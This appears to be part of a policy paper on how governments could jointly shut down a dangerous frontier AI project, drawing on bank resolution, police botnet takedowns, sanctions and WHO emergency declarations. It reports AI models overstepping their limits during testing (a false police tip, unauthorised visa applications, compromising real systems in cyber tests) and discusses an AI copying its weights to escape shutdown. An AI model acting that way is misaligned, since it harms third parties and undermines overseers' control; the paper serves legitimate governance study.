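Mehta comes closest to proposing a resolution regime for AI. The paper matches six parts of bank regulation with AI equivalents. Its equivalent of a living will is an "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plan" that would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. The proposal covers the systems that developers use internally, where most existing laws are weakest. Each country would have its own coordinator, and the coordinators would share a reporting format and recognize each other's work. But Mehta says little about what a shutdown plan would contain or how several countries would carry one out. The two US agencies Mehta suggests as coordinators have no mandate to require incident reports from developers, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot.

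Under Perez's proposal, an interruption plan would bind everyone needed to stop a system, including cloud companies, before the developer deploys it. An agency could order them to halt specified activity to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. The agency would also specify in each order who may approve a restart. Perez wants the companies to verify where an order comes from, because a system that obeys anyone who sounds official is easy to hijack. The plan would involve companies in several jurisdictions, but Perez does not propose a group of host governments to direct them.

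Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to confirm that it had carried out a shutdown order, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would verify this through audits or inspections. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. As introduced, the bill covers companies that offer the technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it would probably not cover a model used only by its developer's researchers. The bill lets the Secretary investigate abroad where the law allows, but it gives host countries no role in a shutdown.

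Other writers borrow from bank regulation for different purposes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests obligations that grow with an AI company's systemic importance. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that the government take over developers that fail financially and run them as national laboratories, which would keep their models in operation. No one appears to have published a proposal for a standing group of home and host regulators with a plan to shut down one AI developer's sites.

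## International police takedowns and sanctions

Police forces have switched off criminals' machines in several countries at once much more often than regulators have closed global banks. A takedown seldom takes more than a few days, but police have often spent years preparing for it. Governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 with far less preparation, partly because they didn't have to find or enter any buildings.

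### Emotet, January 2021

Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Its operators sold other gangs access to the computers, which the gangs used to steal data or install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Investigators found about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected in less than ten months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

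Authorities in eight countries took part in disrupting the Emotet malware, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). German investigators had been working on the case since August 2018, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021). Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners spent nearly two years mapping Emotet's servers and took down at least 700 of them on January 26, 2021, the agency said in a statement reposted as WiredGov's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021).

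Besides disconnecting servers, the police replaced the Emotet malware on machines in their territory with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded this file during a routine update, and it cut them off from Emotet's operators.

The FBI also told authorities in more than 50 other countries about compromised addresses there, but the operation did not depend on all of them acting that day. Dutch police said that two of the three primary servers were in the Netherlands (Krebs on Security, 2021). A few governments could take over the worldwide network because its controls were concentrated in their territory. Control of a frontier project's administrator accounts might likewise let a few governments shut it down, unless each site can run without those accounts.

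### The steps of an action day

Europol and Eurojust, two European Union agencies, usually coordinate these operations. Europol supports police forces, and Eurojust supports prosecutors and judges. Neither can seize a server, so national authorities have to do that under their own law.

The operation against LockBit, which Eurojust (2024) called the world's largest ransomware group, shows how they work. Authorities from ten countries took part.

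1. A national authority asks Eurojust to open a case. France did this in April 2022.
2. Investigators pool their evidence and work out which servers matter. Europol held 27 operational meetings on LockBit and four technical sprints of a week each.
3. Prosecutors agree on who will do what, and prepare the legal steps in each country. Eurojust held five coordination meetings for this.
4. Investigators may enter the target's systems secretly. British officers infiltrated LockBit's network before they took over its main administration system, according to Cisco Talos.
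5. On the agreed date, each country's police act on the servers there while a command post keeps them in step. For LockBit the post was in London, and three Europol experts worked there.
6. Authorities freeze money, help victims and follow up new leads.

On February 19, 2024, at about 8 p.m. GMT, Trend Micro saw several of LockBit's sites stop responding. By 9 p.m. they displayed a police notice. The police took down 34 servers in eight countries and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. The visible part of the takeover lasted about an hour and came 22 months after Eurojust opened the case.

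*Information Sharing in the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (Brammer 2024) describes how the FBI secretly gained access to the Hive ransomware group's servers in July 2022 and stayed for seven months. The FBI collected keys that unlocked victims' files and gave them to the victims, saving them an estimated $130 million in ransoms. Police could reduce the harm while they prepared the takedown because they could see what the gang was doing. Governments watching an AI system improve itself would gain little from seven months of observation unless they could also limit what it did.

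### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame targets the malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer. It has become a series of operations, so the participants don't have to build a new coalition each time. Eurojust has helped authorities exchange information and synchronize their actions since 2022.

Police took down more than 100 servers, seized over 2,000 internet domains and arrested four people on May 28 and 29, 2024, according to Fortune (2024). They took down more than 300 servers over four days in May 2025, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025), and more than 1,025 over four days in November 2025, according to SC Media's *Europol takes down more than 1,000 malicious servers in Operation Endgame*.

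The latest round of Operation Endgame ran from June 15 to 19, 2026. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that authorities from eight countries neutralized 326 servers and 142 domains belonging to three malware services. Eurojust met with the participants beforehand to plan the week, and Europol passed information between them as they worked.

Even an experienced coalition therefore spreads its work over several days. This may suit criminal servers, which police can shut down in batches, but it would be slow against an AI system that could copy itself after the first shutdown. The rounds also targeted different malware, so the server counts don't show whether the coalition is improving.

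### What came back, and how soon

The Emotet botnet returned in November 2021, almost ten months after the takedown, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). In April, the police had removed the malware from all infected computers. Emotet's operators rebuilt the botnet using another one, TrickBot, which installed Emotet on computers it had already infected.

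In October 2020 a group of companies took down 94% of TrickBot's most important servers, yet it was the world's most common malware in three months of 2021, according to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues. The remaining 6% was enough for TrickBot to recover and later revive a second network.

The best measurements of how fast takedown targets recover concern DDoS-for-hire services, or booters. A customer pays a few dollars, and the service floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) followed two rounds of seizures, recording visits to the seized sites and comparing four separate sets of attack data.

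| | December 14, 2022 | May 5, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from buying a new domain to working again | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Seized domains registered in the United States | 88% | 69% |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for six weeks at most | No clear effect |

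About a quarter of the services seized in December were working again within 19 hours. Those that returned drew 80–90% fewer visitors than before, but attacks fell only temporarily, perhaps because customers had moved to new services. Even that drop may have been partly seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas.

Nine of the 11 services seized in May had also been seized in December. Their operators had learned to set up new sites faster, and the drop in American registrations suggests that some had moved their domains out of reach of the authorities who seized the old ones. The evidence is weak because the May round included only 13 domains, but it matches the behavior that Premise 4 predicts after a warning.

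Other studies also find that takedowns have short-lived effects. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found only a temporary reduction in attack traffic after the FBI seized 15 booter sites in December 2018. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites earlier research showing that most takedowns had minimal effect after six weeks. It adds that operators who escape prosecution may come back with a network that is harder to take down.

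LockBit was back at a new address within days of the takedown, but payments to the group fell by 79% in the second half of 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024*. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* counted 154 victims that LockBit claimed between its relaunch and mid-May 2024, down from 268 in the same period a year earlier. The group seems to have padded that list, since at least 48 of the 154 were repeats from before the takedown.

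A year later someone leaked a database from LockBit's new version. Gray, Manatova and colleagues found in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* that 11.5% of its victims had paid, compared with 54% before the operation. The leaked database covered a cheap entry-level service that LockBit's leader dismissed as insignificant, so the takedown may not explain the whole decline.

*What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, examines 17 ransomware groups that were active when authorities acted against them. Eight carried on, seven stopped and two changed their names. The groups that stopped had most often lost the server on which they published stolen data, although nine of the 13 experts interviewed beforehand had expected such seizures to be mainly symbolic. The sample is small, and a group that changed its name unnoticed would appear to have stopped.

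These recoveries are more relevant to copies of a model than to AI data centers. Booters lost their domain names, which cost a few dollars to replace, and many kept their other equipment. Seizing a domain name is therefore similar to suspending customer access. A developer could not replace a lost campus in 19 hours, but if someone would rent it the chips, it could restart a saved copy of the weights about as easily as a gang restores its software.

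LockBit's lasting losses are also a poor guide to how a takedown would affect an AI project, which could continue without customers. LockBit depended on criminals trusting it with their business, and the police ruined that trust by showing that they had been inside its systems.

Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small interventions over a single large one. This makes sense against gangs, which do limited harm between interventions and lose customers with each one. But each small intervention would give another warning to an AI system that was close to escaping control.

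### Legal help without an action day

Police can carry out a takedown quickly because the participants have already done the legal work. Without that preparation, a government that needs evidence or a seizure abroad normally uses mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities formally ask another's for help.

An investigator drafts the request for evidence, and the justice ministry checks it and sends it to its counterpart abroad. Lawyers there check that it meets local law, which often requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. A local prosecutor then gets a court order, the police carry it out, and the evidence goes back through the same offices. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

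Several routes are faster.

**24/7 contact points.** Each member of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, must have an office that answers foreign requests at any hour. The office can have data preserved for at least 60 days so that nobody deletes them while a formal request is processed. Preservation alone does not give the requesting country the data or shut down any machine.

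**Freezing orders.** Under a 2018 EU regulation, a court or prosecutor in one member state can ask another to freeze property that may later be confiscated. In urgent cases the receiving authority has 48 hours to decide and another 48 to act. Servers can be frozen this way, so this is closer to a shutdown than the other routes, but four days would be a long time in an emergency.

Since August 18, 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in most EU countries to order a service provider in another member state to hand over data, without first going through that state's justice ministry. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to someone's life. The order applies to companies that offer services in the EU, wherever they store the data.

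Eight hours is fast enough to be useful. An order could make a cloud company reveal which customer was using a group of servers, information that outsiders lack about several large AI sites. But the order only produces data, and officials would need a different power to switch anything off.

All of these routes serve criminal investigations. A developer running an unreleased model for its own researchers may have committed no crime, in which case prosecutors could not use them. The law can be vague even for ordinary takedowns. One public prosecutor told Meurs and colleagues that the legal code does not explicitly describe a takedown, so officials have to weigh the proportionality of each one. Host governments that wanted police to help with an AI shutdown would need to establish a legal basis beforehand, either by making it a crime to continue after an emergency order or by using the national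 security powers described earlier.

### Freezing Russia's reserves, February 2022

Russia's central bank had about $640 billion in reserves when Russia invaded Ukraine. Some of this was gold in Russia, but much of it was deposits and securities at foreign institutions. To freeze those, a government only had to forbid the institutions to follow the central bank's instructions.

American and European officials began planning sanctions in about November 2021, when US intelligence began warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. They prepared measures against commercial banks and exports in some detail, but agreed to freeze the Russian central bank's reserves only after the invasion began.

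| Date | What governments did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, February 24 | Russia invades. The United States and its allies announce sanctions on large Russian banks, but not on the central bank |
| Friday, February 25 | The EU adopts further sanctions and freezes President Putin's personal assets |
| Saturday, February 26 | The European Commission, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany and Italy announce that they will restrict the central bank's use of its reserves |
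| Sunday, February 27 | EU foreign ministers back the plan, and Japan joins the allies' statement |
| Monday, February 28 | The US Treasury bans transactions with the central bank before American markets open. The EU adopts its own ban. Britain and Japan announce theirs |
| Tuesday, March 1 | The British and Japanese measures take effect |
| Friday, March 4 | Switzerland, which had adopted earlier EU sanctions on Monday, bans transactions with the central bank |

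The governments therefore announced the freeze about two days before any of them had put it into law. A senior American official told reporters on Monday that allies had seen the central bank trying to move assets over the weekend, and that the Treasury had acted before the markets opened for that reason. Most markets were closed, so the bank could not move much, but an AI developer that heard on a Saturday of a shutdown planned for Monday could copy its weights at once.

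The freeze covered about $300 billion, nearly half of the reserves. Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium, held the equivalent of roughly $210 billion of that, so a single EU regulation froze about two thirds of the money. Switzerland acted four days after the United States and the EU, but the delay hardly mattered because it later reported only 7.4 billion francs of the central bank's assets, less than 3% of the total.

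The freeze is also good evidence for acting together. After earlier American sanctions, Russia had cut the dollar's share of its reserves from over 40% to about 11% and bought more gold, yuan and euros. This protected it fairly well against the United States acting alone, but offered little protection when the EU, Britain and Japan joined in, since about a third of the reserves were in euros. The sanctioning countries could not freeze the gold and yuan, which together made up nearly 40%. A developer that feared only its home government might likewise move compute to countries that later joined the shutdown.

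The reserve freeze is better evidence of how fast governments can agree and issue orders than of how fast those orders would stop a data center, because the banks only had to refuse to move the reserves.

### Preparation and execution compared

The table measures preparation from different starting points, because the public record rarely shows when governments decided to act.

| Operation | Preparation | Time over which authorities acted | Share of the target reached |
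|---|---|---|---|
| BCCI, 1991 | 13 days after the auditors' draft report; over a year after their first written evidence of fraud | One day for the main offices; 24 days for 44 countries | Nearly two thirds of the countries within 24 days |
| Emotet, 2021 | About 29 months from the start of the German investigation | One day for the main servers; the clean-up of infected computers came three months later | Control of the whole network, for almost ten months |
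| Booters, December 2022 | Unclear | One day | About half of the services then operating |
| LockBit, 2024 | 22 months from the opening of the Eurojust case | About an hour for the main sites | The main platform and 34 servers; total unknown |
| Operation Endgame, June 2026 | Unclear for this round; Eurojust support since 2022 | Five days | 326 servers; total unknown |
| Russian reserves, 2022 | About three months of general planning; two days from the invasion to the announcement | Two days for the United States, EU, UK and Japan; four more days after February 28 for Switzerland | Nearly half |

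The last column is the weakest because agencies announce how many servers they took down but rarely how many they missed. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, offers a method for comparing operations, meant to keep officials from equating publicity with impact.

The police cases also make coordination look easier than it is. Agencies publicize operations that stayed secret until the chosen day and then worked. They may never announce one that failed because a suspect learned of the plan and moved the servers, or because one government refused to help and the others gave up. Investigators can also choose targets whose important servers are in friendly countries and avoid those sheltered by the countries that host them. The short execution times in the table are therefore close to the best that such coalitions can do.

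The preparation times are biased the other way. Emotet's investigators did not have to act before a point of no return, so they could take another month whenever it would improve the case. They also spent much of that time finding hidden servers and identifying their owners. Governments could list most of a frontier project's large sites in advance, with the developer's help or from power and property records. But they could not easily enter the developer's network in secret, because a developer with good security would probably notice the officers, and the AI system might too.

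## Agreeing that a system warrants emergency shutdown

BCCI's regulators had written evidence of fraud for more than a year before they agreed to close the bank, and then closed it within two weeks. Governments hosting a dangerous AI project could lose time in the same way, because they would have to agree about a system most of them had never examined.

The developer holds most of the evidence about whether a system warrants shutdown. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, while regulators largely lack the computing power and staff to run their own tests. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years, which by their account is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

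Some of the evidence would also be secret, to protect the company's business or to avoid helping attackers exploit a flaw. Even the governments that saw it might disagree about the tests, as Anthropic and the US government did over the June 2026 order. A country without its own experts would have to take another government's word, and a country with a lot of money in the project might not want to rely on it.

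### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had instructed it to make up tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The instructions forbade submitting anything destructive but did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

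Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on October 7. The police had never noticed the tip because their system had marked it as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic didn't learn what had happened until 72 days after the tip, and the call to the police came nine days later. A strict duty to report incidents could have shortened the delay by only those nine days. The tip did little harm, so a company might well notice something more alarming sooner, but governments can't agree that an incident warrants a shutdown until someone has discovered it.

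The same review found 20 visa applications that a test model had submitted through a State Department web form, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on October 8. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a White House task force then said AI companies must disclose and fix such incidents, but specified no penalties. This should help American officials learn of incidents, but the UAE or Malaysia would probably still learn of one only if the company or the US government chose to tell them.

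### Three kinds of trigger

Governments could agree in advance to act on a measured capability, an observed incident or the judgment of experts.

A capability trigger can be hard to apply objectively, even though it is a number. Suppose governments agreed to act once AI had doubled the speed of a developer's progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was almost exactly that, but it was too uncertain for officials to tell whether Anthropic had crossed the line. Developers have the same trouble with their own thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model was capable enough to require them. Closing data centers as a precaution would be much more disruptive than adding safeguards. Reaching a capability trigger also doesn't show whether people still control the system, and several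 competing developers might reach the same number within months of each other.

An incident trigger depends on something that has already happened, but governments can still disagree about what the incident means. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* stresses that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, so the cause "was not a model deciding to break out."

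This suggests a configuration error, but when Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. The company judged the behavior misaligned but narrow, since the models kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to hide their actions. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether the incidents were a testing mistake or a warning about the model.

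Governments could avoid some of this argument by defining the trigger as an act, whatever its cause, such as a model copying its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control. During the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, some British hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution long before anyone had formally blamed a group linked to North Korea. But such a clear trigger may come too late, when a copy is already out of reach.

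Experts can consider weak signs that no single number or incident would capture. But expert judgment is the easiest trigger to contest, because experts disagree and governments can pick the ones they prefer.

### The declaration on COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) relies on expert judgment to declare a public health emergency of international concern. Its director-general makes the decision after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The committee on COVID-19 first met on January 22 and 23, 2020. Its members were divided, and it advised against a declaration for the time being. It met again on January 30 and changed its advice. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency that day. Confirmed cases had risen from fewer than 600 to nearly 8,000 in the week between the two meetings.

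The committee had a reason to wait, because at its first meeting nobody had confirmed that the virus was spreading between people outside China. But it also complained that it could only recommend declaring an emergency or not declaring one, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

The week's delay probably mattered less than what governments did afterward. The declaration didn't oblige them to adopt any particular measure, and many did little in February. Wilkinson and colleagues describe national responses ranging from voluntary measures in Sweden to China's "zero-COVID" restrictions. They blame disputes over the origin of the virus, politicized expertise and WHO's lack of enforcement powers. Governments could also do little in response to an expert panel's findings on AI unless they had promised beforehand to act on them.

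They also conclude that governments cooperate best when the harm is undeniable and affects all the major powers equally. This is discouraging for an emergency shutdown, which is supposed to happen before the harm. The 2008 financial crisis, their main example of a successful response, had already frozen credit in every large economy by the time governments responded.

### How many states should have to agree

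Suppose four states must decide whether an alarm is real. Each accepts a true alarm with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1, and for now they make their mistakes independently. If each accepts with probability p, the chance that all four do is p⁴, and the chance that at least three do is

p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p)

The table compares four possible rules.

| States that must accept the alarm | Chance of acting on a true alarm | Chance of acting on a false alarm |
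|---|---|---|
| All four | 66% | 0.01% |
| Any three | 95% | 0.4% |
| The home state and any two others | 87% | 0.3% |
| Any two | 99.6% | 5% |

Unanimity would miss a third of real emergencies, while the three-state rule would miss about one in 20. But the three-state rule would also shut the system down for more false alarms, which could matter a lot if real emergencies are rare. If only one alarm in 1,000 were true, about 87% of shutdowns under unanimity would be justified, compared with only 20% under the three-state rule.

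Unanimity also gives a lot of power to a state that doesn't want to act. If one of the four states accepted true alarms only half the time, the chance of agreement would fall from 66% to 36% under unanimity, but only from 95% to 85% under the three-state rule.

However, states still have to carry out the shutdown after a vote. If an outvoted state hosts a large site, it must have promised to carry out the majority's decision, or the others need a plan that works without it. The home state's cooperation matters most, because the others could not stop an American project without the United States. So the third rule in the table is probably the most realistic for such a project.

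### Shared evidence

The calculation assumes that the four governments judge independently. In practice, they would probably all read the same report from the developer or one intelligence agency. If that report was wrong, it could mislead them all.

Suppose that half the time the states judge independently, as before, and half the time they all follow the shared report, which is right 90% of the time. Each state is still as accurate as before, but the chance that at least three of the four accept a false alarm rises from 0.4% to 5.2%, about 14 times as high. Requiring all four to agree lowers that chance only to 5.0%, and it lowers the chance of acting on a true alarm from 92% to 78%. When governments share their evidence, requiring a fourth signature adds delay and an opportunity to refuse, but little protection against false alarms.

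In December 2026, Britain publicly confirmed an American finding that outsiders could not check. On December 2, US agencies warned that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was "new" and "valid". The center had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency.

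People without access to the classified material had little information. The same day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses, but they still withheld the details.

The case shows that close allies can quickly agree about an alarming and secret finding. Whether Britain provided a second opinion is unclear, since the center hasn't said whether its experts checked the mathematics themselves or reviewed the Americans' work. The discovery was also easier to verify than most AI dangers would be. Anyone who has a method for breaking a code can try it, but no comparable test can prove that a model will soon escape control. The United States has also shared intelligence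 with Britain for decades, which it has not done with Malaysia.

The two governments agreed on the facts but still disagreed about how urgently to act. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Britain kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems have until the end of 2030.

A plan for AI emergencies could give at least two teams from different countries the original logs and access to the model, so that each could run its own tests and judge the system more independently. This would take longer and expose more people to a dangerous system. But if the teams separately reached the same result, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than agreement among four ministers who had read the same summary.

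### Bodies that could assess the danger

Several organizations already do part of this work. The international network of national AI institutes is the closest to a shared technical authority. Its members work together on testing methods and run joint tests, and some have access to models through agreements with developers. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal powers in a crisis and to have the network host rapid-response teams. They think it would be most feasible to start with allied countries that already share intelligence. But Norway, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia were not members when the network was founded in November 2024, so some of the likely host states would have had no part in its work.

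Scientists from over 30 countries contribute to the International AI Safety Report, which gives governments a common account of the risks from AI. The report could help officials understand a warning, but it takes months to review published research and doesn't assess whether one company's unreleased system is dangerous today.

Outside evaluators have begun working inside the laboratories, where they can see such systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations. The evaluators publish their findings, but the companies can redact confidential information. In an emergency, a host government might need the redacted parts, and it has no evident right to see them.

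Published "red lines" describe dangers or behavior that nobody should accept from AI. More than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for global red lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and some draft treaties include them. A red line can trigger a shutdown only if there is a test for whether someone has crossed it and a body that decides whether they have.

No existing organization has both access to the developer's evidence and the authority to tell several governments that they should act. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the G7 summit in June 2026 to call for an international forum that would set testing standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". Such a forum would have something close to the necessary access to evidence. The US government, whose participation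 would matter most, opposes multilateral agreements that could weaken its industrial advantage.

### False alarms and late decisions

Governments that agreed on the probability of an emergency could still disagree about whether to act, because they would weigh the two possible mistakes differently. Let C be the cost of shutting down a harmless project, and L the loss from failing to stop a dangerous one. A government that wants to minimize its expected losses should act when the probability of danger is greater than

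C / (C + L)

If one government thinks that leaving a dangerous system running would do 99 times as much harm as shutting down a safe one, it should act at a 1% probability of danger. A host state that expects ten times as much harm from a false alarm, but the same harm from a dangerous system, should wait until the probability passes about 9%. If the evidence showed a 5% probability of danger, the two would reach opposite decisions even though both understood it correctly.

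A false alarm could do serious damage. Hospitals and other customers might lose services they depend on, the developer could sue, and investors might avoid a country that had closed a data center unnecessarily. A false alarm could also make states less likely to believe the next one. If one mistake reduced each state's chance of accepting a true alarm from 90% to 70%, the chance that all four would accept the next one would fall to 24%, and the chance that at least three would to 65%.

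Waiting too long could be much worse, because governments can usually turn data centers back on but may never regain control of a system that has spread. Evidence also tends to improve as the danger grows, so a government that insists on certainty may get it only when a shutdown no longer works. This is the best argument for acting on a fairly low probability. But if officials could make L as large as they liked, the same argument would justify a shutdown for almost any alarm.

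A temporary halt would make the choice easier. Governments could stop the project's computing for 72 hours, leaving the hardware and weights intact, and guard the sites while experts examined the system. If this reduced the harm from a false alarm by nine tenths, the reluctant host state in the example should be willing to act at a probability of about 1%, like the other government. A temporary halt would resemble the intermediate alert that WHO's committee wanted in 2020. All the sites would still have to stop together, because even a short halt would warn the project that governments were considering a longer one.

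The governments would also have to decide in advance what happens if they still disagree when the 72 hours end. If the project may restart unless they vote to extend the halt, a state that wants it running only has to prevent agreement. If the sites stay off until the governments vote to reopen them, a state that wants the project closed could use the same tactic to keep a developer with a harmless system shut down indefinitely.

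## What Gulf and European host states stand to gain or lose

A government can accept that an AI system is dangerous and still hesitate to close the data center that runs it. It may own part of the developer, need the site for its economic plans, or distrust the government requesting the shutdown. It can join, delay while it studies the evidence, or refuse.

Most hosts will be tempted to delay, because delay protects their investment without openly defying anyone, and a few more days may show that the alarm was false. But if a shutdown only works within a day or two, taking a week to decide has the same effect as refusing.

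### A host's calculation

Suppose a shutdown works if every necessary state joins and fails if any of them stays out. A necessary host should then join when

p × q × L + S > K

Here p is the host's estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous, and q is the probability that all the other necessary states join. L is what the host would lose if the system escaped control, K is what it would lose by joining, and S is the penalty other governments would impose on it for refusing.

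Suppose K is 1, L is 50, p is 5%, and nobody puts pressure on the host. If the host is 90% sure the others will join, the left side is 2.25 and it should join too. If it is only 30% sure, the left side falls to 0.75 and it should stay out, even though it thinks the system is equally dangerous in both cases. A threat worth 0.5 would then raise the left side to 1.25, and the host should join.

A necessary host can't leave the work to others, because the shutdown fails without it. Its main fear is closing its site at a loss, only for another state to make the shutdown fail. The United States could ease that fear by closing its own sites first, but under Premise 4 that would warn the project. If a host's site is too small to matter, closing it makes nobody safer, so only S gives that host a reason to act.

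### Gulf money in the developers

Abu Dhabi is investing in OpenAI, whose models it also hosts. In October 2026, OpenAI was in talks to raise $30 billion from MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment firm, and BlackRock, an American asset manager (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*). By November, OpenAI had cut the target to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost reported that a group of Emirati investors including MGX had committed billions of dollars and would probably put in the most (TMTPost, 2026, *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*). OpenAI reportedly received the first $11 billion on November 6, but the sources for that report did not name the investors (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

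The new shares would bring little formal control, since $5 billion buys 0.4% of the company at that valuation. Other developers have Gulf investors too. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, and the fund and MGX have both backed xAI.

A stake in the AI company gives a government a strong reason to argue against a shutdown beforehand, but a weaker reason to keep its own site running afterward. If the United States closed the American sites, OpenAI's shares would lose much of their value whatever Abu Dhabi did. An investor that foresees this will dispute the grounds for a shutdown. Regulators gave Abu Dhabi no effective warning before they closed BCCI, a bank it owned, but they didn't need Emirati officials to carry out that closure. They would need those officials to close a data center in Abu Dhabi.

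OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, according to Deutscher. After that, a state fund that learned of a coming shutdown could try to sell its shares, and a large sale might alert the developer.

The loss on the data center itself is smaller than its full price. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at $30 billion to $50 billion. If the owner has to earn that back in five years, an idle gigawatt costs it roughly $16 million to $27 million a day, or $50 million to $80 million for a 72-hour halt. If the project closed permanently, the owner could rent the chips to another developer, provided officials had not seized them.

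### AI as a national plan

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing. Soliman, who spoke to officials in the region, writes that Gulf leaders consider them top-priority national projects.

Among these host states, the UAE is the furthest along in hosting and using OpenAI's models. The models already run on chips in Emirati data centers, where they help officials check food import applications, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*. The UAE is therefore a host state even though Stargate UAE has not opened. On November 2, OpenAI signed a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary to supply government, businesses and schools. Another agreement covers investment analysis for Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor. As the Emirati government uses OpenAI's models more, a shutdown would interrupt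 more of its work.

Saudi Arabia's Humain aims for about 6 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2034, but one financing deal of up to $1.2 billion covers at most 250 megawatts, according to Atalan's *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*. Qatar's state-backed AI company, Qai, has formed a $20 billion joint venture with the investment firm Brookfield. For now, Qatar probably matters more to a shutdown as an investor than as a host.

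The Iran war has made customers ask how reliable these sites are. Atalan reports that Indian data center companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts of capacity within a couple of weeks, some from Gulf customers. A government trying to win such customers back won't want a reputation for shutting down its tenants whenever the US government asks. But Atalan expects the most "governable" campuses to have an advantage, and customers might prefer a host with a published emergency procedure to one whose ruler decides alone.

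### The terms of the Abu Dhabi campus

The United States and the UAE announced their planned 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025. The main published terms are in two Commerce Department documents, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) and *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, a short outline of the agreement.

| Question | Published terms | What they leave open |
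|---|---|---|
| Who builds and owns it? | G42 builds the campus | Who owns the chips in each building (probably G42 at Stargate UAE) |
| Who operates it? | American companies, according to Commerce Secretary Lutnick; G42 "in partnership with" them, according to the main text | Who has the final say at the site |
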